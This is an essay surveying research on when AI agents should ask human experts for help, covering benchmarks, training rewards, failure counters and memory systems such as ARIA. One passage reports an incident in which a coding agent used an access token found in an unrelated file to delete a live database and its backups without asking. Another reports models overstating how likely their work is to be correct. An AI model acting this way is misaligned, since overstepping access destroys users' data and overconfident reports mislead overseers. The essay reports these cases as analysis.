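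The researchers consider their most important result to be the model's improvement in a domain it had not trained on. They take this as evidence that the model has a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone.

### Newer models and better instructions

Leading models have since improved a great deal. Trinh and colleagues' leaderboard for the benchmark listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 76.0% in early December 2026. These figures appear to be the share of tasks solved across both domains with ask_human available. Models in the original tests solved 75 to 89% of tasks when they had all the facts, so the newest ones have closed most of the gap.

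Part of the rise may come from changes in the test. Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3%, up from 24% in the paper, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 35.3%, up from 20%, while GPT-5.4's score has hardly changed. The fairest comparison is within the leaderboard, where Claude's score doubled from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2. Developers may also have trained models on the 200 of the 300 tasks that are public, or on similar ones.

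General ability has grown too. According to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, the best models now solve about 99% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, the successor to the collection that supplied the coding tasks. But a more capable model isn't always better at asking. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 35.3% on HiL-Bench, below the older Opus 4.7 at 41.7%, although the margins of error overlap. By contrast, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the coding tasks in Trinh and colleagues' own tests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and its gap recall was twice as high.

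Better instructions can also bring out some of this judgement without any training. When Scale Labs tuned the written instructions for two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex went from solving 7% of tasks to 53%, but Anthropic's Claude Code rose only from 3% to 15%. It makes sense to try new instructions first because that is much cheaper than training a model, though it may help some agents much less than others.

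### Rewarding a question for what its answer adds

HiL-Bench's training reward requires a list of planted gaps, but other methods get their training signal from different data. An early one, STaR-GATE (2024), had a model practise asking questions, kept the conversations that ended in good answers and trained the model on those. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) object in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that this approach doesn't identify which question helped. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards each question separately.

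In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" (past losses it can set against future tax), and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been told it could ask said "Could you provide more context?", received a rewording of the request, and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

The reward for a question works as follows:

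1. The model asks, and a simulated user who knows the real intention replies.
2. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct final answer given the whole conversation.
3. The frozen copy estimates it again with the reply deleted.
4. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities is the *counterfactual information gain*. The question's reward is 0.3 times this gain, within fixed limits.

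If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and the reward is about 0.42. A reply that doesn't change the probability earns zero. This resembles the value of information, except that the program measures it after the reply and already has the correct answer, which is possible only in training. When Li and colleagues let the model under training score its own questions, it ended up asking questions about 23% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% when a frozen copy scored them.

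A second reward covers whether to ask at all. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for either failing to ask about one or asking about a clear request. It gets nothing extra for answering a clear request directly.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables and then removed each reward in turn:

| Training | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Answer score (out of 1) |
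|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |
| Without the reward for when to ask | 17% | 4% | 0.736 |
| Without information gain | 76% | 17% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.683 |

The model asks questions mostly because it is rewarded for judging when to ask. This reward requires people to label each training request as ambiguous or clear, which few companies have done for their own work. Information gain mainly makes the questions more useful.

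Only 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so if the model asks about 26% of the clear ones, about three in five of its questions are unnecessary. Without training, though, a model that could choose between asking and answering did worse, asking about 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones.

### Imitating a program that asks well

A model can also learn by copying an expert questioner. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* uses a small conventional program as the teacher. The program assigns a probability to every possible hidden state, updates them after each answer, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. If the questions are yes-or-no and the answers are reliable, this is the question whose two answers are closest to equally likely.

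The student, Llama 3.1 8B, learned from thousands of the program's conversations on three puzzles:

- To guess a secret word out of 40, the student needed 3.4 attempts on average. The untrained model needed 32 and the teacher 2.3.
- The student fully worked out three hidden logic circuits in 93% of cases, up from zero.
- In the third puzzle, the student recommended films after asking a simulated user to compare pairs of them. Its choices ranked on average in the top tenth of the user's preferences, whereas the untrained model's were no better than chance.

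Students did best when they also copied the teacher's beliefs. In the word game, this meant listing the words still possible before each guess. Students that copied only the guesses needed 19.2 attempts. They usually gathered enough information to identify the word within three guesses, but then lost track of it and failed to use the answers. A 70-billion-parameter language model was a much worse teacher than the small program, and its students solved almost none of the circuits.

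This method teaches the student what to ask but not whether to ask. The circuit and film puzzles give the student a fixed number of questions, and in the word game it keeps guessing until it succeeds. The teacher also needs a complete list of possible hidden states, which isn't available for a company's private vocabulary. The skill didn't transfer either, as students trained on two of the puzzles did no better than the untrained model on the third.

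### Learning from missed and unnecessary questions

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated household robot that helps simulated people over several days. Every hour, the robot sees what a person is doing, guesses the person's intention, and then guesses what help they need. It can ask a question at each step. Afterwards, a judging program compares the robot's own guess with what the person wanted. A question counts as necessary if the guess would have been wrong.

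This definition has an advantage over planted gaps, because it depends on what the robot already knows. A question that is necessary on Monday may be unnecessary on Friday, once the robot has learned the person's habits. The reward, with c for the cost of a question, is:

| | Robot's own guess is right | Robot's own guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts without asking | 1 | −1 |
| Robot asks | −c | 1 − c |

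The robot trained at the end of each simulated day. Its policy often asked many questions at first, then asked fewer or levelled off as it built up a history. It was among the more accurate methods and asked less often than a version that relied on a few written examples. A policy trained by learning to defer did about as well, which suggests that feedback on missed and unnecessary questions matters more than the exact training method.

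### Drawing out unstated requirements

The rewards described so far penalise unnecessary questions or limit their number. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* does not penalise them, although the model can ask at most five questions. It uses writing tasks, such as planning maths lessons for seven-year-olds, that 266 professionals in 25 fields helped to create. The model sees the goal and the background facts, but the recommended procedure and the required format are hidden. After each question, a simulated user identifies the hidden sentences it would need to answer it. The question earns 1 point if there is at least one such sentence and 0 otherwise.

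GPT-4o then wrote the final text from the answers. The texts met 65% of the professionals' requirements with questions from a trained 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% with questions from that model before training. Training the same model to copy invented conversations lowered the score to 46%. In 30 side-by-side comparisons, human judges preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and those of OpenAI's o3-mini 20% of the time.

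The sample questions are less impressive. For the maths lessons, the trained model asked how to create "a flexible lesson-plan framework that adapts to real-time student engagement". A teacher who wants help with a lesson plan would expect the assistant to work that out. The simulated user can answer easily because it is given the hidden procedure, and a broad question that touches one hidden sentence earns the same reward as a precise one. And the judges rated how inspiring the questions would be in a brainstorming session.

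### The asking threshold hidden in a reward

The designer of a training reward still has to decide in advance how much an expert's time is worth. In PACT, if p is the chance that the robot's own guess is right and c is the penalty for asking a question, acting earns 2p − 1 on average and asking earns 1 − p − c. Asking is better when p is below (2 − c)/3. With a penalty of 0.2, the robot does better to ask when its guess is less than 60% likely to be right.

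The same calculation for the other rewards gives very different results:

| Reward | Asking pays when the chance that the question is needed exceeds |
|---|---|
| *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* | 0% |
| Trinh and colleagues, task with four gaps | 15% |
| Li and colleagues, reward for when to ask | 33% |
| He and colleagues, question cost of 0.2 | 40% |

HiL-Bench awards 0.3 points for a successful question, plus 0.25 for coverage, and deducts 0.1 for a miss, so a one-in-six chance of success is enough to justify asking. That threshold may suit a team with a patient expert and serious consequences for errors. Another team might find that the same model asks too often. It couldn't change the threshold as easily as it could with an external calculation, unless the model had been trained with varying penalties stated in the request. It seems sensible to combine the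 two approaches, using a trained model to identify possible gaps and a separate rule to determine which are worth an interruption.

### Seeing gaps or expecting them

Every task in HiL-Bench has at least three gaps, and a model can't pass without asking. A model trained on such tasks might learn to recognise missing information, or it might just learn that something is always missing and question whatever looks doubtful.

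Expecting gaps can't explain all of the improvement, because the model has to name the missing fact to get an answer, and training raised precision as well as recall. But the transfer between coding and databases, which Trinh and colleagues consider their strongest evidence, doesn't show whether the model learned to see gaps or only to expect them. Both domains use the same tool and reward and have about the same number of gaps per task, so either would transfer equally well.

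The researchers could restore the missing facts, leave ask_human available and count how many questions the trained model still asks, but they report no such count. The nearest evidence is from Li and colleagues, whose training on the financial tables included mostly clear requests. Their model had not learned to ask about everything, since it asked about only 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two general-knowledge tests that it hadn't trained on. But it also asked about 26% of clear requests about financial tables, which would be a burden in ordinary work. If only 5% of requests were missing information, about 85% of its questions would be unnecessary.

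The simulated expert makes HiL-Bench easier than real work in two ways. It always has the exact answer, and it replies "irrelevant question" when the agent's doubt is unfounded, which loses the agent only 0.1 points in training. But it also makes the benchmark harder by rejecting vague questions, when a colleague would often ask what the agent meant.

The benchmark also includes only knowledge gaps with a single, exact answer. This makes scoring reliable but excludes most practical know-how, such as when to dig for stone in Minecraft.

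## The case for asking only after the model has failed

Some researchers propose that an agent try the task alone and ask a person only after its attempts have visibly failed. Confidence scores and trained judgement both depend on how well a model assesses its own knowledge, and these researchers argue that a failed attempt is a more reliable signal than the model's self-assessment. They add that trying first spares the expert questions the agent can answer without help.

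A model's estimate of whether its own work is correct can be far off. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a fresh copy of each model how likely the finished work was to be correct. The average estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex was 73%, but only 35% of its work was correct. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Estimates made during the work were little better. They fell over time in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed, so a drop in confidence was a poor reason to call for help.

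Counting failures is already standard advice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* tells developers to set a limit on an agent's retries or actions and to bring in a person when the agent exceeds it.

A single failure is weak evidence that an agent lacks knowledge, because agents also fail by chance. Suppose an agent lacks essential knowledge for half its tasks and always fails them, but has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the rest. The probability that it lacks the knowledge for a given task is 67% after one failure, 80% after two, 89% after three and 94% after four.

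Trying first can also take less time than the asking threshold suggests. In the earlier example, an agent that was 60% confident did better to ask a 5-minute question than to risk 20 minutes of rework. But if a wrong guess is obvious at once and takes only a minute to undo, the agent loses that minute plus the 5-minute question in 40% of cases. That averages 2.4 minutes, less than half the time spent by asking at the start.

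### How AHCE asks for help

The fullest version of this proposal is AHCE (Active Human-Augmented Challenge Engagement), the Minecraft agent that *Requesting Expert Reasoning* introduced in February 2026. It works as follows:

1. A language model breaks a goal, such as crafting a stone pickaxe, into sub-tasks. A separate controller carries them out, working only from the image on the screen.
2. A sub-task that exceeds a set number of steps counts as a failure. The agent adds one to a counter of consecutive failures, revises its plan and tries again.
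3. When the counter passes three, so at the fourth failure in a row, the agent calls for help.
4. A second language model questions a human player in writing. It reads each reply and can ask follow-up questions.
5. It then writes a corrected plan, which the program adds to the planner's instructions. If the controller is trapped, for instance looking for wood in a desert, advice such as "get out of the desert" can also trigger a ready-made movement, like walking forward for ten seconds.

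The agent doesn't learn when to ask. The researchers fixed the count, and a few lines of code apply it. They used reinforcement learning only on the second model, which questions the expert and turns the advice into a plan. They trained it on MuSiQue, a collection of questions that each require several facts from different places. None of the questions involved Minecraft. The model learned to get information from an outside source, and in the game that source was a person.

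Rewriting the advice matters because experts leave things out. A player who writes "dig down" may not think to mention that the agent needs its pickaxe in hand, or to explain what it should do when it reaches stone.

### What the advice added and what the module added

Ten people with Minecraft experience served as experts, each for a run of 15 tasks in newly generated worlds. The researchers compared the full system with the agent working alone and with a simpler version that showed the expert the agent's log of actions and used the reply unchanged.

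| Version | Success on medium tasks | Expert's time | Success on hard tasks | Expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 64% | 0 s | 10% | 0 s |
| Expert reads the log | 86% | 81 s | 68% | 310 s |
| Trained module, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 57 s | 78% | 122 s |
| Trained module, 32 billion parameters | 96% | 33 s | 82% | 79 s |

On easy tasks, the agent always succeeded alone and never called anyone.

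Most of the improvement on hard tasks came from having a person to ask. Success rose by 58 percentage points when the expert simply read the log, and the larger module added another 14. If the tasks divide evenly among the three levels of difficulty and each version had ten runs, each success rate is based on 50 attempts, and the module's 14 points are seven extra successes. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten, but the 58-point gain is far too large to attribute to chance.

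The module's clearer benefit is that it cut the expert's time from 310 to 79 seconds. An expert who gets a log has to work out what went wrong before giving advice, but can often answer a question right away. However, timing started when the expert began to read, so the figures leave out the wait for a reply and the interruption to the expert's other work.

The simpler version lacked both the better questions and the better use of the replies, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The researchers also didn't try an untrained model in the module's place, so we don't know how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

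It's also unclear how much of the 58 points required a human. It is public knowledge that stone needs a pickaxe, and the agent lacked this fact partly because it had nothing to search. The researchers make a fair point that a game wiki couldn't look at an agent wandering on the surface and suggest digging, but a second language model might. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) found that coding agents often got stuck in loops because of flawed reasoning, and that adding a second agent as an expert solved 22.2% of the problems they had previously failed to solve. Sometimes a fresh look helps a stuck agent more than new facts would, so it makes sense to try a second model before a person, since the model is cheaper.

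### How many failures to allow

The researchers then varied the failure limit on two tasks. On the medium-difficulty task, making a wooden sword, the success rate stayed at 100% with limits up to five. On the harder task, making a stone pickaxe, the success rate dropped sharply with any limit above three. Raising the limit from one to three on the harder task cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. With higher limits, the expert's time levelled off at 50 to 60 seconds, and the total time became much less predictable because some runs were lucky and others got stuck in long loops.

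Extra attempts can do harm even in a game, and even if the agent asks in the end. According to the researchers, more failures in a task with many stages give the agent more chances to get into a state from which it can't recover. The right limit on attempts therefore depends on the task, and three was a compromise between the two tasks here.

A uniform count also treats all failures alike. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to classify failures before responding. Retrying after a few seconds may work if a server is busy, but a request without the right permission will fail every time. *RegenHarness* (2026), a control system for robots, has a separate sequence of responses for each kind of failure. A robot that can't find an object looks again and then changes its view, while one that has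 attempted something unsafe stops and hands over to a person. The program can also forbid the robot to repeat a failed action without new evidence. Missing domain knowledge is like missing permission, since walking across the surface a fourth time is unlikely to help an agent that doesn't know where stone is.

Another option is to let the model decide whether to ask once a failure has occurred. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots that collected rubbish from a mock home, with OpenAI's o3 as planner. After each failed action, o3 could retry or call an operator, who took over by remote control and then reported in words what they had done. The robots made more progress with this help than they did alone. But this approach relies again on the model's judgement, which the failure count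 was supposed to avoid.

### Acting, asking or reading an instrument

A failure counter shows that something is wrong, but not whether a person is the best source of help. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied that decision with a simulated robot arm. They induced each failure, so they knew its cause. If the arm dropped an object, for example, the grip might be too weak, the object too heavy or its surface too slippery. Each cause needs a different repair, so a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair.

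The robot can act on its own diagnosis, ask a person, or read an instrument. The instrument readings are force measurements from its wrist and gripper, which the program summarises in ten lines of text. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1 unit and a wrong one adds 10. The penalty is normally 3 for a question and 0.5 for a reading. A script plays the person, naming the true cause 80% of the time, giving an unhelpful reply 15% and naming a wrong cause 5%.

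If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the average loss from acting is 11 − 10p. The average loss from asking is 6 − 1.5p, since the robot falls back on its own diagnosis after an unhelpful reply. Asking is therefore better when p is below 59%. The threshold rises to 82% if the question itself adds 1 to the loss and falls to 24% if it adds 6. If it adds 10, the robot should never ask.

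Pathak and Krishna gave the choice to six open vision-language models (7 to 16 billion parameters), which take images as well as text. When the models had to say from camera images why an object was dropped, they were right 31 to 34% of the time. Always naming the most common cause would have scored 40%. At that accuracy, the models should have asked whenever the penalty for a question was below about 5.3 units and acted on their own diagnosis when it was higher.

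None of the models properly adjusted how often they asked to the penalty for asking. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked about every failure, whether the penalty was 1 or 10. InternVL3 asked about 97% of dropped objects at the lowest penalty and 77% at the highest. Llama 3.2 asked about 19 to 29% across all penalties, which was too few when the penalty was low. Cosmos-Reason2's rate ranged from 11% to 89% depending on the wording of its instructions. It asked least when told to ask if its chance of being right was below a threshold, because it always estimated that chance at 100%.

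How often the models chose "cannot be determined" was no more informative. Qwen chose it for every dropped object when it came last in the list, but only 3 to 6% of the time when it came first.

Asking was still very valuable. The four models with enough recorded questions to measure its effect reached the right diagnosis in 70 to 81% of the cases where they asked, close to the script's own reliability. The two models that Pathak and Krishna examined most closely never asked "what went wrong?" and mostly tried to confirm or rule out a particular cause, usually not the one they were least sure about. This did not put them at a disadvantage, because the wording of the questions had no effect on the replies.

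The wording of the replies mattered more. The scripted replies normally named the cause in terms close to the listed options. When they instead described what a bystander might notice, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77% to 48%. Two other models lost about six points or less. People tend to describe what they see, so some models would need a step like AHCE's module to infer the cause from such descriptions.

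For dropped objects, the force measurements were often the best source. A small program trained on them identified the cause 98.6% of the time, while the best one trained on camera images managed about 55%. The language models used the measurements less well, but four of the six reached 46 to 54% from the text summary alone, and Qwen reached 51% with both the summary and the images. By Pathak and Krishna's formulas, that accuracy gives Qwen an average penalty of about 6.4 units for taking a reading, compared with 5.5 for asking and 7.9 for acting on the images. Asking is slightly better than taking a reading, but if the penalty for each question is 6 units, the total for asking rises to 8.5 and taking a reading is best. With the small program's accuracy, the average penalty for a reading would be only 1.6 units, and there would be no reason to ask a person.

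The tests were small, with 35 or 36 failures of each type, and larger models may well choose better. With any model, it makes sense for developers to stage failures before they put a robot to work, measure how often it diagnoses each type correctly, and decide when it should ask based on that record and the drawbacks of asking and of not asking. This supports trusting observed results over the model's own assessment, but developers need more than a count of failures.

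### Failures that raise no error

Waiting for failure works only if a person or program detects the failure. This is easy in Minecraft, where the agent either has a stone pickaxe or doesn't. Databases report only some mistakes. *TAHOE* (2026), a system that writes database queries, distinguishes queries that the database rejects from those that run but return the wrong data. Detecting the second kind takes a known correct answer or a person. If an agent invented a limit for "quick" pit stops, AHCE's failure counter would stay at zero and the agent would never ask.

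In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*, Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues (2026) collected 110 requests for data about objects in the night sky and let models repair queries that caused an error. With Claude Opus 4.6, the only errors left after repair were one undefined column and the queries that ran out of time. Repair did not help with queries that ran but returned the wrong rows, and some of those were wrong because the model lacked specialist knowledge. Even with repairs, Claude found exactly the right rows for 97% of simple requests but only 44% of medium and 59% of hard ones.

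Wrong filters, such as an invented pit-stop limit, are common. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports 288 cases in which a query ran but reflected a misreading of the question, and 129 of these were wrong filters. The mistaken beliefs that Trinh and colleagues found in the GPT models' work on HiL-Bench often raised no error either.

Unnoticed failures quickly cancel the time saved by trying first. In the pit-stop example, trying first took 2.4 minutes on average when every wrong guess was noticed immediately. If half of the wrong guesses go unnoticed and each causes 20 minutes of rework, the average rises to 5.2 minutes, slightly more than the 5 minutes needed to ask at the start.

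Supporters can reply that developers should add checks that expose more failures. *PV-SQL* (2026) extracts explicit conditions from a request and checks that the query contains them. If someone asks for the "top five" and the query neither sorts the results nor limits their number, the program reports an error and the model tries again. Stricter review can also help. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing models to look for bugs instead of judging whether the work was correct, the share of failed tasks that got a confident pass fell from 72% to 45%.

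Checks like these catch slips and contradictions, but they can't compare the pit-stop query with the right limit unless someone has already supplied it. A check could, however, flag any number in a query that appears in neither the request nor the documentation. This wouldn't show that 25 seconds was wrong, but it would show that the agent had made it up, which is enough reason to ask.

### Attempts that can't be undone

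Some failures are obvious but too damaging to allow even once. In April 2026, a coding agent was doing routine work for PocketOS, which makes booking software for rental businesses, when it ran into mismatched login credentials. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted a live database and its backups without asking the founder, Jer Crane. The deletion took about nine seconds, as Good Morning America's *AI agent error causes mayhem at tech company* (2026) also reported. A failure counter would have recorded the credential mismatch, but a limit of three failures would still have let the agent try its own fix.

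OpenAI's guide therefore has a second trigger, which brings in a person before any sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes action, such as a large refund, however few failures have occurred. To apply it, developers must know which actions are reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or would cost too much. An agent can always discard its own notes and beliefs, but it can undo only some of its changes to the outside world.

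Developers can make more attempts reversible by running them on a copy or saving earlier states. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The agent is instructed to use the tool when recent actions repeat without progress, contradict earlier findings or depend on an assumption that now looks mistaken. A database agent with such a tool could safely try several repairs before asking anyone. The tool would help less with the pit-stop count, because the query changes nothing in the database and the harm begins when a colleague relies on the number.

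## The case for storing experts' answers for later use

Under the fourth proposal, an agent stores every answer it gets from an expert so that it does not have to ask again when a later task has the same knowledge gap. Supporters think an answer is largely wasted if it is used for only one task, because the same gap usually comes up again.

Storage also changes when an agent should ask. With a 5-minute question and 20 minutes of rework, the asking threshold for the pit-stop count was 75%. If ten requests depend on the same limit for "quick" and the agent would repeat its guess each time, a wrong guess causes 200 minutes of rework, and the threshold rises to 97.5% (1 − 5/200). An agent with a memory should therefore ask often when it is new to a job and less as its store fills up.

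### How ARIA learns from experts

The most complete system of this kind is ARIA, which He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, uses it to screen customers of its payment service, TikTok Pay. A search program compares each new customer with lists of people under sanctions, suspected fraudsters and others who pose a risk, and ARIA decides whether the customer and the listed person are the same person. A match usually stops the customer from opening an account. The rules for what counts as a match change often and sometimes conflict.

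ARIA handles each case as follows:

1. It makes a first judgement, using the model's general knowledge and any relevant stored rules.
2. It answers a set of questions about that judgement, such as what it has assumed, how well it knows the rules involved, and whether the decision fits similar past cases.
3. It rates its confidence as high, moderate or low.
4. If the rating is moderate or low and the budget allows another question, it asks an expert, who also sees the self-questioning.
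5. It extracts rules, explanations and worked cases from the reply and stores each one with the date and the status "valid".
6. It looks up similar stored items and compares them with the new one. An item that the new one replaces becomes "superseded", and one that the new one merely casts doubt on becomes "potentially outdated".
7. If it can't tell how two items fit together, it sends the expert a follow-up question, which also counts towards the budget.

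In one case, the customer is Li Xiaoming and the listed person is Li Xiao Ming. Their birth dates agree, but the list gives no nationality. ARIA first judges them to be a match. When it questions that judgement, it finds that it has a rule about spaces in names but none about missing nationalities. It therefore asks an expert for both a verdict on this case and the general rule, which can be used to settle other cases.

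In another example, a stored rule requires Chinese names spelled in Latin letters to match exactly. An expert then allows small variations, such as Zhang and Zang, for common names if the birth date matches exactly. ARIA follows up by asking whether this is an exception to the old rule or replaces it everywhere.

When the next case arrives, ARIA ranks its stored items by

score = validity × recency × relevance.

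Validity is 1 for a valid item, 0 for a superseded one and between 0 and 1 for a potentially outdated one. Recency is e^(−λt), where t is the time since the item was last validated and λ sets how fast recency falls. Relevance measures how close the item is in meaning to the case. The score is the product of the three factors, so a superseded item scores zero however relevant it is.

Suppose recency halves every 100 days. A valid rule with a relevance of 0.9 that an expert confirmed 200 days ago scores 0.225, less than a rule confirmed today with a relevance of 0.3. That is reasonable where rules change often, but it also lowers the scores of old rules that are still correct. Oddly, marking an item as potentially outdated can raise its score, because ARIA also resets the item's date. If such items have a validity of 0.5, marking the old rule this way would double its score to 0.45.

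### The TikTok Pay test

He and colleagues ran ARIA on 11,846 real cases in date order, with staff from TikTok's compliance teams as the experts. Only 156 cases were true matches. They compared ARIA with other ways of using the same model, GPT-4o, and varied the budget from 50 to 1,000 questions. Converted from rates to counts, the results for 1,000 questions are:

| Method | Matches found (of 156) | False alarms (of 11,690 non-matches) |
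|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no expert | 110 | 4,046 |
| Same amount of expert knowledge, stored before the start | 130 | 2,967 |
| Questions about random cases | 134 | 2,727 |
| Questions when confidence is low (uncertainty sampling) | 136 | 2,510 |
| ARIA | 139 | 2,308 |

Most of the gain doesn't depend on how ARIA chooses its questions. ARIA found 29 more matches than the model alone, but uncertainty sampling found 26 more and asking random questions found 24 more. The difference of three matches between ARIA and uncertainty sampling could easily be luck. ARIA's advantage in false alarms, about 200 fewer, is more reliable because it comes from a much larger number of cases.

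The random questions also give a rough check that stored answers help with later cases. A thousand of them would cover about 8% of the cases, including some 340 of the model's 4,046 false alarms, but false alarms fell by about 1,320. At least three-quarters of that drop must therefore have come from applying answers to cases the expert never saw, which is good evidence for the proposal's main idea.

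The researchers also removed parts of ARIA one at a time, with a budget of 100 questions:

| Version of ARIA | Matches found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 130 | 3,013 |
| Without ranking by date | 130 | 3,108 |
| Without self-questioning | 127 | 3,134 |
| Experts give only verdicts | 124 | 3,345 |
| Without conflict detection | 125 | 3,357 |

Getting explanations and resolving conflicts mattered more than self-questioning. The differences in matches are small enough to be due to chance, but the false alarms follow the same pattern.

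ARIA still raises many false alarms. Its specificity (the share of non-matches it clears) is 80.26%, so it wrongly flags 2,308 of 11,690 non-matches, or about 17 people for every true match it flags. Denying all of them an account would be unacceptable, so people would have to review the flagged cases. A manual review takes 12 minutes, according to He and colleagues. Reviewing all 2,447 flagged cases would therefore take about 490 hours, compared with about 2,370 hours for every case. That saves about four-fifths of the work, but the 17 true matches that ARIA missed would go through without review.

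A bigger budget wouldn't have solved this. With no limit on questions, ARIA stopped after 3,121, missed 9 matches and still raised about 1,386 false alarms. It had presumably rated its confidence as high in these cases. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might well do better.

### Contract clauses and the falling value of answers

In the second test, the agent had to sort 13,101 clauses from commercial contracts into 41 types, such as confidentiality or governing law. A language model with access to the correct labels simulated the expert. To imitate a changing field, the researchers varied the mix of clauses and some of the expert's interpretations during the test.

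With a budget of 2,000 units, ARIA classified 63.6% of the clauses correctly. Uncertainty sampling reached 57.9%, knowledge stored in advance 57.4%, and the model alone 48.7%. ARIA's method therefore contributed more here than at TikTok Pay, although the expert here was simulated, always available and had the answer key, which made it easy to learn from.

The results at different budgets show how much each further question was worth to ARIA:

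| Part of the budget | Extra correct decisions per question, TikTok Pay | Extra correct decisions per unit of budget, contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 100 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| 101 to 500 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | not tested | 0.4 |

(A question about a contract used between one and three units, depending on its type.) An answer that nobody reuses can correct at most one decision, so the first row shows that early answers helped with many later cases. Beyond 500 questions, the gain is no larger than if the expert had just decided the cases, probably because common gaps come up early and later questions concern rarer ones. A team that adopts this approach should expect most of the benefit from the first few hundred answers and could then reduce the budget.

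### A growing lexicon

Answers can also be stored in simpler forms. *Handling Open-Vocabulary Constructs in Formalizing Specifications* (Hasan, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) studies programs that translate technical documents into formal logic, so that software can be checked against them. A sentence about network storage might contain the phrase "is a regular file", which the experts want to write as is_regular(). A program might reasonably choose a different term, and only the experts know which they prefer.

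The researchers call their version of the problem *dynamic knowledge-augmented parsing* (DKAP). The lexicon starts empty. After each translation, the expert corrects any wrong terms, and the program stores each correction as a phrase paired with its formal term. For the next sentence, a search component finds the entries that seem relevant and passes them to the language model. The model doesn't need retraining when the lexicon grows.

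With this system, called ROLEX, GPT-4's F1 score for the experts' terms rose from 48% to 77% on 100 sentences. Hasan and colleagues also estimated the expert's effort, counting one unit for reading each translation and one for each term that needed correcting. The total fell by 32.9%, from 237 units to 159. Corrections fell from 137 to 59, but the expert still had to read all 100 translations. An agent that asked only about unfamiliar phrases could reduce that reading too.

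With smaller models, the savings were 24.3% on the same task, 16.3% on computer commands and 5.6% on Python code. These are best cases, because the researchers picked the model that gained most on each task and took the corrections from the answer key instead of from an expert. The saving on Python was small because the search component found only about 20% of the relevant entries. Even when the model received the right entry, it didn't always use it, which accounted for 56% of the wrong terms in the worst translations.

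### A knowledge graph that people correct

In *AdaptBot* (Singh, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a simulated household robot stores facts in a *knowledge graph*, a network of objects and their properties. A language model plans a task, such as making an omelette, and a program checks each step against the graph. If the plan mentions a tomato and the graph has none, the model tries again. After a set number of failures, the robot asks a person.

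An object can be unknown to the robot for three reasons. If the robot has confused it with something it knows, the person names the right object. If the object doesn't exist in this kitchen, the person says so. If it exists but is missing from the graph, the robot asks about its properties, such as whether it can be sliced or fried, and adds them to the graph.

On 30 recipes, human judges scored GPT-4o at 45% alone, 57% with the graph, and 91% with the graph and human help. The help added only 8 objects or classes and 73 connections to the 772 already in the graph. On 12 cleaning tasks, the score rose from 44% to 76% when a single item, a mopping cloth, was added. One answer can evidently help a lot when many tasks depend on it. But the scores don't separate the benefit of reusing an answer later from its benefit to the task at hand.

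Once people could help, the older GPT-3.5 reached 99% on the cleaning tasks, better than GPT-4o. Its graph also gained five entries, compared with one for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 may have made more mistakes that the program could detect, and so learned more from people.

### Ripple-down rules

Long before language models, ripple-down rules let people build an expert system while already using it. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (Compton, Preston and colleagues, 1996) explains the method, in which an expert adds a rule only when the system gets a case wrong. This spreads the work of acquiring knowledge over daily use. Pathologists built PEIRS, a large system for interpreting laboratory reports, this way without a programmer's help.

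The program stores each rule with the case that prompted it. Suppose one rule sets a 25-second limit for quick stops, and the engineer rejects a count for a circuit with a long pit lane. The program shows the engineer the new case next to the one behind the old rule, and the engineer picks a feature that distinguishes them, in this case the circuit. The program then adds "at this circuit, the limit is 29 seconds" as an exception to the old rule. The exception applies only to cases that reach the old rule first, so it can't affect unrelated decisions.

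ARIA extracts general rules from an expert's reply. Compton and colleagues hold instead that experts give their knowledge in the context of a particular case, even when it sounds general, so the context has to be stored with it.

### Interviewing the expert first

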